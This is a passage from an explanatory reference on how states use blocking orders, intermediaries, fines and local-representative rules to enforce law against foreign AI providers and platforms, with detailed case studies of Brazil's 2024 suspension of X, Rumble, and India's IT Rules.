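# National Blocking Orders and the Enforcement of Law Against AI Providers

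## What a blocking order is, and how an AI provider differs from a platform

A blocking order is a decision by a court or agency that requires someone to make an online service unreachable within a country. Governments have mostly used such orders against social networks and websites that operate from abroad and ignore local law. Brazil's suspension of the social network X in 2024 is the best-known case, and Turkey, India and Russia have also blocked platforms or threatened to. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), an academic overview of internet censorship, records restrictions in democracies too, including censorship in Spain during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and more recent platform bans in Nepal and Indonesia.

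AI developers now raise the same problem. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to generate fake nude pictures of real people, and a developer in another country refuses to obey. The state can issue a fine, but it cannot search the developer's headquarters, seize its servers or freeze its main bank accounts, because these are all abroad. It can act only against the developer's local staff and assets, if it has any, and against the local firms that carry the service to users.

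A country in this position, with users of the service but a developer based elsewhere, is the host state. The developer's own country is the home state, and its government has direct power over the company. When the US government barred foreign nationals from the two most advanced models of Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, the company switched both off for everyone, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*. Regional governments within the home state also have options that a foreign regulator lacks. In September 2026, Florida's authorities asked a court to block ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI’s ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026). An American court can order OpenAI directly and punish disobedience by ordinary means.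 Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, adds that American states can use their existing powers to limit AI to certain users, tasks and places. A regulator in Nairobi or Santiago can write the same restrictions but has to find someone else to carry them out.

That someone is usually an intermediary, a firm between provider and user that the state can order to act. Access providers, app stores, cloud hosts and payment companies all qualify, though the scope of the category depends on the law. Under the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator Ofcom may ask a court for an "access restriction order" against a service if it considers that a milder order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the country, or would probably be insufficient. The Act gives internet access services and app stores as examples of facilities that an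 order can cover. French courts have applied the category more widely in piracy cases. TechRadar's *DNS resolvers aren’t a censorship tool* describes a successful action in 2024 against firms that look up internet addresses, and an order against five VPN companies that the Paris Judicial Court granted to the broadcaster Canal+ in May 2025.

### How a network block works

Everything a user sends to a chatbot passes first through an access provider, the company that supplies the home or mobile connection. States often turn to these companies because a government can easily list them all and its jurisdiction over them is seldom in doubt, according to *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Research Task Force. A network block is a block that access providers carry out without the service's cooperation, and they can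 do this in a few ways.

Blocking by domain name interferes with the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. People type names such as "example.com", but computers find one another by number, so a server called a resolver looks up the number for each name. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) explains that, in a DNS block, the resolver checks each name against a list and returns a false or modified answer for those on it. The method is cheap, but the service stays online, and users can find it again by switching to a foreign resolver. DNS blocking also works only on whole domain names, so a state can use it to block a chatbot's domain but not one kind of answer the chatbot gives.

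When a site is blocked by IP address, the access provider's equipment discards all traffic bound for the site's number. Changing resolver no longer helps, because the block doesn't depend on the directory. The user has to send the traffic through another machine, which is why Hall and colleagues call the method crude but extremely effective. It is crude because one number often serves many unrelated sites. The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) gives the example of a pirate streaming site and a small online shop on the same server, where an order against the streaming site also blocks the shop. This unintended loss of lawful services is called collateral blocking.

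Traffic inspection examines the data being sent as well as the address. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the equipment cannot read what a user asks a chatbot. However, the message that opens an encrypted connection often includes the destination's name unencrypted, and the equipment can drop the connection if that name is on a list. Hall and colleagues report that this filtering is widespread in China, Egypt, Iran, South Korea, Turkey and several other countries. It is more precise than blocking a shared IP address, but much more expensive because machines must examine traffic in transit. Engineers are working on standards that encrypt the name as well.

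Throttling means slowing a service's traffic until the service is barely usable. The access provider identifies the traffic by one of the methods above and limits its speed, in the hope that users will go elsewhere. Throttling quickly makes a video platform hard to use. A chatbot that exchanges short passages of text needs far less capacity, so a state would probably have to slow it almost to a standstill before users noticed.

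A content delivery network is a company that keeps copies of its clients' material on servers in many places, close to their users, and passes on their traffic. A single service may use hundreds or thousands of IP addresses, which makes it difficult to block by address. Many clients share the same servers, so blocking an address also risks cutting off unrelated services. But the delivery company is itself an intermediary, and if it has servers inside the host state, the authorities can direct an order at it too.

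A VPN (virtual private network) routes a user's traffic through another country inside an encrypted connection. The local access provider can see traffic going to the VPN but not where it goes from there, so it can't match the traffic against a list of blocked domain names or IP addresses. The VPN company can see more, which explains Canal+'s interest in it.

### How an AI model reaches its users

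An order to block a social network has obvious targets, the app and the website. But an AI model reaches people by several routes, and a firm that could block one often has no control over the others.

| Route | What happens | Whom the host state could order to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app or website | A person uses the developer's own product, which runs on the developer's servers | Access providers, app stores, payment companies |
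| API | A customer's software sends requests to the model on the developer's servers | Access providers, for requests that start inside the country; the customer itself; a cloud host that offers the model locally |
| Feature inside another product | An office program or a phone passes the user's request to the model | The firm that makes or sells the product |
| Reseller | A firm buys access to the model and sells it on | The reseller, if it is in the country; otherwise access providers and payment companies |
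| Downloaded open weights | Someone runs the model's published parameters on their own machine | Download sites, cloud hosts, and businesses that offer the model to others |

The consumer app is the most visible route to a model, but it may not bring in the most revenue. Other software sends requests to a model through an API, which inter.capital, an investment site, describes as Anthropic's largest channel by revenue, ahead of direct contracts with large companies. API customers pay for the amount of text they process and commit to no minimum. An order that lists only the chatbot's web address can leave the API reachable, because the API generally has its own address.

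Even an order that names the API's address may miss much of the traffic. For example, a bank in the host state may run its customer-service software in a data center across the border. Requests to the model start in that data center, so no domestic access provider carries them. To stop them, the state has to forbid the bank to use the model. This is legally easier than pursuing the developer, since the bank needs its license to operate, but it disrupts a domestic firm that may have done nothing wrong.

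If a model is a feature inside another product, the state can order the product's maker to switch off that feature alone. Such an order is narrow and quick if the maker can comply. If the maker cannot or will not, the state must either leave the model available or block the whole product, which might be an office program that thousands of businesses use for other things.

Resellers make blocking harder for providers as well as states. Anthropic practices geoblocking, meaning that it chooses not to serve certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, some groups still reached its services, for instance through subsidiaries, and the company tightened its terms in response. A provider that wants to keep a country out can examine its customers' accounts and payments, but a host state that blocks an unwilling provider lacks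 that information. With open weights, the trained parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, there may be no account to examine, and no order can reach every copy already on a private disk.

### How the two kinds of company compare

States learned to use blocking orders on platforms, and some of what made those orders work does not carry over.

A social network is valuable because of the people already on it. A user who leaves alone loses contact with the rest, so users tend to wait for a blocked network to come back, or to move together. A long block is therefore a greater threat to the platform than a short one, because once a whole community has settled elsewhere, its members have the same reason to stay there. A chatbot's value depends little on who else uses it, so each user can leave alone and the replacement works from the first day.

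Users can therefore replace a blocked AI provider more easily than a blocked platform, though how easily varies by country. Dawn links the absence of American products from China to the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. After the American restriction on Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would move toward domestic alternatives. China is unusual in having the engineers and money to build replacements. In a smaller host state, users would more likely move to another foreign provider or to open weights, which would still hurt the blocked company but may leave the authority with the same dispute over a different model.

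AI providers also differ from platforms in how they earn money. Large social platforms do so mainly by selling advertisers the attention of local users, which a block removes at once. AI providers rely on subscriptions and business customers. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money is beyond a host state's reach, because a multinational can sign its contract in one country and use the model in another. A subscription, unlike an advertisement, also keeps bringing in money during a block, at least until the user cancels.

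A platform that sells advertisements to local firms usually needs a local sales team, and therefore an office, a bank account and employees whom a court can summon. A provider that sells chatbot subscriptions can charge customers' cards from its headquarters abroad and employ nobody in the country. But providers that seek corporate and government contracts tend to open local offices, so the developer with the most to lose in a country often has the most staff there.

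A local shop that advertises on a blocked platform loses one way to reach its customers, but a firm that has built a blocked provider's AI model into its operations may be unable to continue those operations. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) recounts a discussion among companies and civil society groups in which Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist, described AI tools with access to workplace messages, email and browsers. Cutting off such a tool interrupts work under way. The firm can usually switch to another model, but it has to retest its software first.

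The main legal difference between a platform and an AI provider is whose words are in dispute. An order to a platform typically identifies a user's post or account, which the platform can remove, and anyone can then check that it is gone. A chatbot's answer is the model's own output, generated only when someone asks, so the provider has nothing to delete. The provider must change how the model behaves, by training it further or filtering its inputs and outputs, and the authority must test many differently worded requests to learn whether the change worked.

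Statutes written for users' posts may not cover AI output. The British blocking power applies only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates, and one-to-one chatbots largely fall outside the Act. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing that gap, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). Anyone drafting an order against an AI provider should establish whether the statute covers the service before considering any network.

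Complying with a blocking order can also have wider effects for an AI provider than for a platform. A platform can hide a post in one country and show it in others. A provcan similarly filter output by country, but a restriction trained into the model applies everywhere the model is used. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, reports that Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to do so for Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The example does not establish that any government asked for those refusals, but it shows why a provider would consider the effects in other countries when deciding whether to obey.

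### Two conditions for leverage

Leverage is how much worse off a provider would be if it refused an order than if it obeyed. The two conditions below for estimating leverage were devised for this reference, not taken from a statute or study, and nobody can measure all their terms exactly.

The compliance condition describes the provider's choice. A provider complies when

*R* + *P* + *E* > *C*

where *R* is the revenue that a block really stops, *P* the penalties the state can actually collect, *E* the exposure of staff and affiliates to arrest, seizure or loss of business, and *C* the cost of complying, including the precedent for other countries. Most services most of the time find the left side larger. As Hall and colleagues observe, a service wants as many customers as it can get, and excluding some content usually looks better than a shutdown.

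*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion. In a hypothetical case, a provider with that revenue earns 2% of it, or $1 billion a year, in the host state, half from consumers and half from businesses. If a block stops 60% of the consumer revenue and 30% of the business revenue, *R* is $450 million a year, less than half of the market's value. If the state imposes a $200 million fine but finds only $20 million in local accounts, *P* is $20 million. The provider has no staff in the country, so *E* is zero, and refusal costs $470 million over a year.

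Now suppose that a filter for this one country costs $50 million. Obeying is then much cheaper than refusing. But if the provider expects ten more countries to demand filters at the same price once it complies, *C* rises to $550 million and refusing becomes cheaper. A state can lower *C* by asking for something narrow that other governments are unlikely to copy, or that they already require.

Under the endurance condition, a state can sustain a block while the loss to its own users and any foreign retaliation stay tolerable. What counts as tolerable is a political matter, and it changes as businesses complain or people find substitutes. Companies already treat retaliation over access to AI as a real possibility. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes the risk that Beijing will respond to American restrictions by limiting access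 to American models. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Such documents list nearly every conceivable risk, so they are better evidence that the company has considered these risks than of how large they are.

The two conditions are linked, because the provider's estimate of *R* depends on how long it expects the block to last. If the provider in the example believes that the state will give up after a month, it expects to lose about $38 million in revenue instead of $450 million, and even the $50 million filter is barely worthwhile. When local firms depend on the service, a block threatens more of the provider's revenue but also does more damage at home for the state. Easy substitution strengthens the state's position,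 because its users lose less and the provider has more reason to fear that they will not return.

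## Brazil and X in 2024: the whole sequence in one case

Brazil suspended the social network X on August 30, 2024, and let it return on October 8, after the company met the demands of the country's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court. The court's papers record what the state threatened at each step, whom it could reach and how X responded, so the case shows how the terms of the compliance condition can change during a dispute. The main document is Moraes (2024), a written vote in Petition 12.404 in which Justice Alexandre de Moraes reproduced his suspension order and asked a five-judge panel to confirm it.

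The conflict began in April 2024, when Elon Musk, the owner of X, said the company would stop obeying Brazilian orders to block accounts. Moraes opened a criminal inquiry into him. International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024) traces the dispute to users who spread misinformation about the riot of January 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court. But the orders that led directly to the suspension came from a different police investigation. Cármen Lúcia (2024), another justice on the panel, explained in her vote that the police were investigating people who had published federal officers' personal data and photographs to threaten the officers and their families.

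### From the account orders to the closed office

On August 7, Moraes gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, including a senator and an adolescent. X also had to stop any payments for their content, hand over their registration data and preserve their posts. The penalty for not complying was R$50,000 a day, about $9,100 at the time. The court emailed the order on August 12 to an address that X used to deal with the Brazilian government, and X did not comply. Google and Meta had received orders for their own platforms and complied within the deadline.

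Moraes then imposed the fine and told a court officer to serve X's legal representative in person. (The vote dates this step to August 3, evidently by mistake, since that is before the order.) The officer could not reach the representative by telephone, and one of X's lawyers said the representative no longer held the post. A public relations employee gave the officer the successor's name and an email address but no telephone number. Nobody answered the email, and the officer returned the writ unserved.

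On August 16, Moraes directed the order to X's lawyers instead and gave X 24 hours to comply. The court emailed the order to one of the lawyers at eight that evening. If X still refused, its new administrator would personally owe R$20,000 a day, lose her position and face arrest. The next day, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff but the service would stay available to Brazilians. It added that the local team had no control over what the platform blocked.

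The threat of arrest raised *E*, the exposure of staff and affiliates, and X responded by closing its Brazilian office instead of blocking the accounts. This left nobody in Brazil who would accept the court's orders on X's behalf.

Moraes called the closure fraudulent because X had made clear that it was leaving to keep disobeying. He also noted that the closure came a day after the panel rejected an appeal by X in a similar case. The panel had held that X had no standing to contest the blocking of other people's accounts. An AI provider would probably have a better claim to a hearing, since an order about its model's answers concerns its own product.

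### How Starlink came to owe X's fines

The court had frozen money belonging to X's companies, but not enough to cover the fines. So on August 24, Moraes turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had about 150,000 subscribers in Brazil. He ruled that X's Brazilian subsidiary and two Starlink companies formed a "de facto economic group" and that each was liable for all of X's fines. Moraes also froze the Starlink companies' bank accounts, financial assets, vehicles, boats and aircraft, according to *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.188 Distrito Federal*, Justice Nunes Marques's preliminary ruling on a challenge to the measures.

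Moraes defined a de facto economic group as companies that are legally separate and have no formal agreement with one another but act under common direction toward the same ends. He began by arguing that Musk controlled both SpaceX and X. Musk held 50.5% of SpaceX's shares and 78.7% of the votes, and SpaceX had a Brazilian satellite authorization for which Starlink's holding company was its legal representative. For X, Moraes relied on a filing in which the Brazilian subsidiary, in defense of its local staff, had said that it could not decide whether the platform obeyed court orders. Moraes took this as proof that Musk made the decision himself. According to the order, Musk held only 9.2% of X's parent company, so this part of the argument rests on his conduct rather than his shareholding.

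Moraes then had to show that Brazilian law allows a creditor to collect one company's debt from another. He cited the labor code, which makes companies in a group jointly liable to workers, and rulings that apply similar reasoning in civil and tax cases. He also cited Article 50 of the Civil Code, under which a court can disregard the separation between companies when someone has abused it.

Partido Novo, a classical liberal party, challenged both the freeze and the suspension. According to its petition, as Nunes Marques summarized it, Moraes had shown no abuse of the kind that Article 50 requires and had skipped the procedure for disregarding a company's separate identity. Starlink had not been a party to the case. Partido Novo added that the army and public schools in remote areas used Starlink's service.

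It also pointed out that the Supreme Court had yet to decide whether a creditor enforcing a labor judgment can collect from a group company that took no part in the trial. This is a serious problem for Moraes's argument, because labor law was his clearest example of group liability, and even there the court had not settled whether a company must first have a chance to defend itself.

Common control is also not enough to support the theory, because it shows that Musk could have ended X's disobedience but not that anyone had used Starlink to hide X's money or evade its debts. According to the order's figures, other investors owned nearly half of SpaceX, and they bore part of the cost of a dispute over a different company. The Brazilian journalist Andréia Sadi reported that judges on the court privately thought the suspension was necessary but the Starlink freeze was excessive.

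Nunes Marques did not lift the freeze. On September 4, he wrote that the full court should hear the challenge and gave the government's lawyers and the prosecutor general five days to comment. On September 13, Moraes released Starlink's assets himself, after the state had taken R$18.35 million from X and Starlink. A single fine of R$50,000 a day would have come to less than R$2 million since August 12, so the total must include several fines that accrued at the same time.

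### The summons and the legal basis for suspension

On August 28, Moraes gave Musk and the X companies 24 hours to name a new representative in Brazil or face suspension. The court posted the summons on X. The court's registry had recorded no reply by 8:08 p.m. on August 29, but that night X published a statement that it would not obey. Paulo Gonet, the prosecutor general, argued that the statement left no doubt that X had received the summons. X's public refusal settled whether the company had received notice, which two weeks of emails and telephone calls had not established.

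The suspension order relies first on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet statute of 2014. According to Moraes, Article 19 makes a platform liable for damage caused by users' content if it disobeys a specific court order to remove that content. A removal order must identify the content clearly, or it is void. Article 11 applies Brazilian law to the handling of personal data and communications when at least one step, such as collecting the data, takes place in Brazil. Article 12 lists penalties, and Moraes cited the third, temporary suspension, in the summons.

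These articles fit the case imperfectly. Article 12 allows suspension when a company breaks articles 10 and 11, which mainly protect records, personal data and private communications. Refusing to block an account falls more naturally under Article 19, which deals with damages. Moraes relied on the broader principle that any company active in Brazil must strictly obey the country's laws and courts. Another country could avoid this dispute with a statute that names suspension as a penalty for disobeying a content order.

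The rest of the legal basis comes from the Civil Code's rules on foreign companies. Under Article 1,134, a foreign company needs government authorization to operate in Brazil and must prove that it has appointed a representative there. Article 1,137 subjects its activities in Brazil to Brazilian law and courts. Article 1,138 requires a permanent representative with power to settle any matter and accept service of lawsuits. According to a legal commentary that Moraes quoted, the purpose is to spare claimants from having to serve the company through foreign courts, which is often so difficult that the claim fails.

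It is unclear whether a company "operates" in Brazil merely because Brazilians can open its website. X had run the platform from abroad and used a Brazilian subsidiary to promote it and earn money from it. An Irish company owned almost all of that subsidiary. Moraes reasoned that the foreign owner could continue in Brazil only while it kept the subsidiary, so X could not lawfully close the office and keep the service running there. This argument is weaker against a provider that never had a local business.

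The Partido Novo objected that the suspension had no specific basis in law and punished thousands of users who had done nothing wrong. It also argued that Moraes had not clearly identified which content broke the law. Cármen Lúcia defended the suspension as a response to repeated defiance, after the court had exhausted milder measures. She stressed that the court had not banned X from Brazil, since the company could return by obeying.

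### What the order required, and of whom

The suspension was to last until X obeyed all the orders in the case, paid its fines and named a representative. The order then gave instructions to several groups.

| Item | Who had to act | What they had to do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anatel, the telecommunications agency | Take every measure needed to suspend X nationwide and report to the court within 24 hours | Took effect; the panel confirmed the suspension on September 2 |
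| 2.1 | Apple and Google | Make the X app unusable on their phone systems, and remove X and VPN apps from their stores, within five days | Moraes suspended it the same day |
| 2.2 to 2.4 | Operators of backbones (the main long-distance networks), access providers and telephone companies | Install technical obstacles to the use of X within five days | Moraes suspended it the same day |
| 3 | People and companies in Brazil | Not use a VPN or similar means to keep using X, on pain of R$50,000 a day | Took effect; the panel confirmed it with narrower wording |

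The item on VPN apps could have caused the most collateral damage. It named seven products as examples, including Proton VPN and NordVPN, and would have removed them for everyone, including people with no interest in X. Moraes said he suspended item 2 because X might still comply once it received the order, and he wanted to spare other companies unnecessary disruption.

The court's papers differ on how much Moraes withdrew. In the vote, he wrote that he had suspended all of item 2. The Partido Novo's petition mentions only the withdrawal of the instruction about VPN apps and treats the access providers' duties as still in force.

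The difference had little effect on the network block. Item 1 already required Anatel to take every necessary measure, and access providers began cutting off X shortly after midnight on August 31. An order to a regulator can therefore reach the whole industry without naming each company. But it cannot easily replace the instruction to Apple and Google, because a telecommunications agency supervises networks, not app stores.

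One access provider, Starlink, told Anatel on September 1 that it would not block X until the court unfroze its assets. Two days later it agreed to comply, although the assets were still frozen.

### The fine for using a VPN

The order set a daily fine of R$50,000 for a person who reached X through a VPN, the same amount Moraes had earlier set for X itself. Its first version covered anyone who used "technological subterfuges" to continue communicating on X. The version the panel confirmed covered conduct intended to defraud the court's decision, and only while the suspension lasted.

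Cármen Lúcia defended this version. She wrote that the court was not prohibiting VPNs, which have many legitimate uses, or presuming that their users were acting unlawfully. The fine applied only to people who used one specifically to get around the suspension.

The Brazilian bar association returned to the court to challenge the fine in a separate constitutional case, ADPF 1190. Nunes Marques summarized its arguments in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.190 Distrito Federal*. The association said that only a statute can make conduct unlawful and set the punishment, so Moraes had acted as a legislator. It also argued that a decision binds only the parties to a case, and the millions of people who used X were not parties. The association called the fine of R$50,000 a day disproportionate because it ignored each person's circumstances and ability to pay.

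Cármen Lúcia did not answer the first two arguments. She explained why the prohibition was narrow but did not identify a law that allowed the court to fine people outside the case. Justice Luiz Fux, another member of the panel, accepted part of the objection. He voted to confirm the order but would have exempted people who had taken no part in the proceedings, unless they used X to circumvent the decision with posts that the constitution forbids, such as incitement to crime. Under his version, someone who used a VPN to read football news on X would not have been fined.

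The association also argued, less convincingly, that fining users could not push the company to obey. Every user who returns through a VPN reduces the company's losses from the block, so deterring those users increases the pressure on the company. A later section examines how many Brazilians risked the fine.

As he had with the other challenge, Nunes Marques sent this one toward the full court without suspending the fine. The suspension of X ended about five weeks later, which also ended the period the fine covered.

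### The Cloudflare episode

On September 18, some Brazilians found X working on their phones again. Abrint, the Brazilian association of internet providers, told NDTV that an update had moved the app to Cloudflare, an American content delivery network. X had previously used its own fixed IP addresses, which access providers could block.

The move to Cloudflare defeated the block because Cloudflare's addresses changed constantly, so any list of them soon became outdated. X also shared those addresses with banks and other large services, so blocking them would probably have blocked those services too. Nor could the access providers block Cloudflare altogether. Basílio Perez, Abrint's president, said in The Star's *Elon Musk finds a (temporary) way around Brazil's X ban* (2024) that over 24 million sites relied on the company, some of them run by Brazil's government and its banks.

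X said it had not meant to evade the order. According to its statement in Silicon Republic's *X 'inadvertently' returns to Brazil after changing network providers*, the shutdown had cut its team off from the equipment that served Latin America, so it changed network providers to keep the service working. Perez suspected the change was deliberate. Ortutay (2024), in *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users*, quoted a person close to Cloudflare who said the company had done nothing specifically to help X. That person expected the workaround to end soon.

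Anatel reported the change to the court the same day, and Moraes concluded that X had again set out to disobey. According to The Brasilians, a bilingual newspaper, he ordered X to stop providing access through Cloudflare, Fastly, Edgeuno and similar services or pay R$5 million a day. This was a hundred times the original daily fine. Moraes directed the order at X, which could undo the change without affecting anyone else, whereas access providers could have blocked that access only by disrupting banks and public services.

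By September 19, Cloudflare had reportedly agreed to separate X's traffic from its other customers' traffic. Once X had its own addresses, access providers could block it as before. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said on September 23 that his company had neither helped X evade the block nor helped the regulators restore it. His denial leaves unclear who arranged the separation, and therefore whether Brazil could rely on the same solution in another case.

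### What X conceded, and what made it concede

X met all the court's demands. It blocked the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid the fines, which came to R$28.6 million, or about $5.2 million, according to The Brasilians. This total is R$10.25 million more than the state had taken by September 13. The difference is consistent with two days of fines at the R$5 million rate, plus a smaller sum. On September 21, Moraes found X's first submission incomplete and gave the company five days to send more documents. He lifted the suspension on October 8.

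The criminal inquiry into Musk outlasted the block. Moraes closed it on March 10, 2026, at the request of Gonet, who had found no evidence for the original suspicion that X had been maliciously manipulated. The closure does not remove the stated basis for the suspension, X's open refusal to obey. But Moraes had also called Musk's conduct criminal in the 2024 order, and the inquiry never produced evidence of a crime. A drafter can avoid this problem by relying on undisputed facts, such as an unpaid fine or a failure to name a representative.

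It is harder to say which pressure made X comply, but it clearly was not the early fines. At $9,100 a day, a year of disobedience would have cost X about $3.3 million, and the court could reach little of X's money. In the compliance condition, this means that *P*, the penalties the state could actually collect, was small.

The Starlink freeze let Brazil collect the fines, but it did not make X comply. X let the August 29 deadline pass while Starlink's assets were frozen, and it still had not met the court's conditions on September 13, when the state collected the fines and released the remaining assets. If the freeze had been the decisive pressure, X would have had the most reason to give in before September 13, but it gave in later.

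Starlink may have agreed to block X to protect its license. Anatel, the agency whose instructions Starlink was refusing to follow, had authorized it to operate its satellites in Brazil until March 2027. Starlink backed down while its assets were still frozen, so it was not simply complying in exchange for their release. Concern for the license is a plausible motive, but it is inferred from the timing. It also explains only Starlink's decision to carry out the block, since X did not meet the court's conditions for another month.

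The block threatened X's sixth-largest market, where it had 21.5 million users according to The Brasilians. More than a million Brazilians joined the rival network Bluesky in the first two days. X was private and did not publish its Brazilian revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate *R*, the revenue that the block stopped. But the timing suggests that lost users mattered, because X was already sending documents to the court by September 21, three weeks into the block and within days of the Cloudflare route closing.

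But Moraes also imposed the R$5 million daily fine that week. Thirty days at that rate would have cost X about $27 million, and he had already shown that he could collect X's fines from Starlink. The evidence doesn't show how much the renewed block and the larger fine each contributed. Most likely they worked together. X was losing its Brazilian users, could no longer get around the block, and faced a penalty that the court could now enforce against Starlink, a valuable business.

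The cost of obeying, *C*, was probably also modest. Gonet cited a press report that Musk had complied with hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. If so, obeying Brazil would not have set a new precedent for X. A provider that had never accepted such an order might have resisted for longer.

### Rumble: the same approach with nothing to seize

In February 2025, four months after X returned, Moraes ordered Rumble to block the channel of Allan dos Santos. Rumble is an American video platform popular with conservative and far-right users, and dos Santos is a Brazilian living in the United States whom the police suspected of belonging to a criminal organization. The order also prohibited new channels for him and payments to him, and it set a fine of R$50,000 a day, the same as in the first order to X.

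The court served the order on one of Rumble's Brazilian lawyers on February 10. His firm replied two days later that it could represent Rumble in the proceedings but had no authority to accept service for the company. On February 17, Rumble's lawyers resigned. In *Petição 9.935 Distrito Federal*, Moraes then gave the company 48 hours to name a representative and prove that it was properly registered in Brazil. The court emailed a Rumble employee twice, and its system confirmed delivery, but she did not reply. Rumble's chief executive, Chris Pavlovski, announced on X that the company would continue to disobey.

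Moraes suspended Rumble on February 21, citing the panel's decision on X as precedent. He reused the X case's conditions for lifting the suspension and again gave Anatel 24 hours to report. This time the order set no fine for VPN users and gave no instructions to Apple or Google. It also named no related company that could pay Rumble's fines. X had left behind a subsidiary with registered capital of R$509 million and a sister company with customers and a government authorization, but Rumble's only representatives before the court were lawyers, who could resign.

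Rumble appears never to have complied. A year later it was still suspended and had evaded the block by hiding its addresses behind another company's network, much as X had done. Anatel expected to block it again within a few days, according to The Star's *Brazil seeks to restore block of Rumble video app* (2026). In July 2026, Rumble was still suing Moraes in the United States, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Rumble ganha mais tempo para defender processo contra Alexandre de Moraes* (2026).

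The comparison supports the view that X's exposed assets mattered, because Rumble had no such assets exposed and a block alone did not make it comply. But this is only one comparison, and the companies differed in other ways. Rumble attracts users partly by refusing to remove what other platforms remove, so obeying Brazil might have done more harm to its business elsewhere than to X's. Brazil kept Rumble largely inaccessible in the country for a year but never got it to close the dos Santos channel, which people outside Brazil could still watch.

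## Getting someone within reach: local-representative requirements

Once Rumble's lawyers resigned, the Brazilian court had nobody in the country who would accept an order for the company. Many governments try to prevent this by requiring foreign providers to appoint a local representative, a person or firm inside the host state who receives orders and, in some countries, answers for breaches. Brazil's Civil Code has a general rule of this kind for foreign companies. Newer laws apply specifically to online services, and several base the requirement on the provider's number of local users or its revenue.

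The representative's most basic use is to let courts formally deliver ("serve") legal documents to the company locally. A court that cannot do this usually has to send the papers through the authorities of the company's home state, which can take months and gives that government a chance to object. With a representative, the deadline in an order starts as soon as the papers reach a local address.

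A regulator can also question a representative. This is especially useful against an AI developer, since only the developer can explain how it changed a model and what tests it ran afterward. An agent who merely forwards letters cannot answer such questions, so a state that wants answers must require the provider by law to give its representative information and authority.

The laws differ most in whether the state can punish the representative. Some require a contact agent, often a law firm, that acts on a written mandate and is not liable for its client's disobedience. Others require a resident officer, a senior employee who lives in the country and is personally liable. A contact agent costs the provider little more than a fee, but a resident officer adds to *E*, the exposure of staff and affiliates in the compliance condition.

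### India's resident officers

India chose to require resident officers in February 2021, when it issued rules for online intermediaries, known as the IT Rules. *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules* (2021), published by the government's press office, PIB, presents the rules as a response to concerns about transparency, accountability and users' rights. The heaviest duties fall on social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India, a threshold given in the online guide *Intermediary Rules 2021*.

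Each of these services must fill three posts. A Chief Compliance Officer ensures that the company obeys India's Information Technology Act and the Rules. A "nodal contact person" is available to the police at all hours, and a Resident Grievance Officer handles users' complaints. According to the IT ministry's *FAQ Intermediary Rules 2021* (2021), the compliance officer and the nodal contact must be different people, but the nodal contact may also handle grievances. A parent company can share officers among its products.

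The Rules expose both the officer and the company to liability. The Chief Compliance Officer must be a senior employee resident in India, and is liable in legal proceedings over users' content if the officer's neglect causes the company to fail to take the required care. The company can lose its immunity under Section 79 of the Act, which normally protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post.

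Twitter, now X, resisted these duties for about two months. A user, Amit Acharya, had found tweets he considered false and defamatory, but Twitter had no Resident Grievance Officer to receive his complaint. He petitioned the Delhi High Court, and Justice Rekha Palli ordered the company to comply, according to JURIST's *India high court orders Twitter to comply with new technology rules* (2021). In June, Twitter appointed an interim officer who was not an employee and resigned within weeks, according to JURIST's *India government* (2021).

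The government then told the court that Twitter had broken the Rules in four ways as of July 1. All three posts were vacant, and Twitter's website no longer showed the contact address it had listed on May 29, according to Zee Business' *Twitter losing immunity due to non-compliance of IT Rules*. The government's affidavit treated the loss of immunity as automatic. This was a practical threat because Twitter was already facing lawsuits in India over child sexual abuse material and an allegedly manipulated video of a hate crime.

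Twitter responded by naming an interim Chief Compliance Officer from July 6. The officer lived in India but worked for Twitter through an outside contractor, as the company admitted in a note to the court quoted by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. The judge found Twitter in total non-compliance and gave it a final week to file better affidavits, according to *Delhi High Court grants Twitter one week time as a last opportunity*. From August 4, Twitter employed officers directly in all three posts. It gave the court their contracts as proof, according to The Wire's *Twitter appointed officers in compliance with new IT rules*.

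India obtained this result without blocking Twitter or arresting anyone. The government threatened the company's immunity while the court set deadlines, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The episode shows that a provider may try to satisfy an appointment duty by naming someone with little standing in the company. A drafter who wants a resident officer should therefore require that the officer be a direct employee with authority to carry out orders.

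### What the officers added in the Karnataka cases

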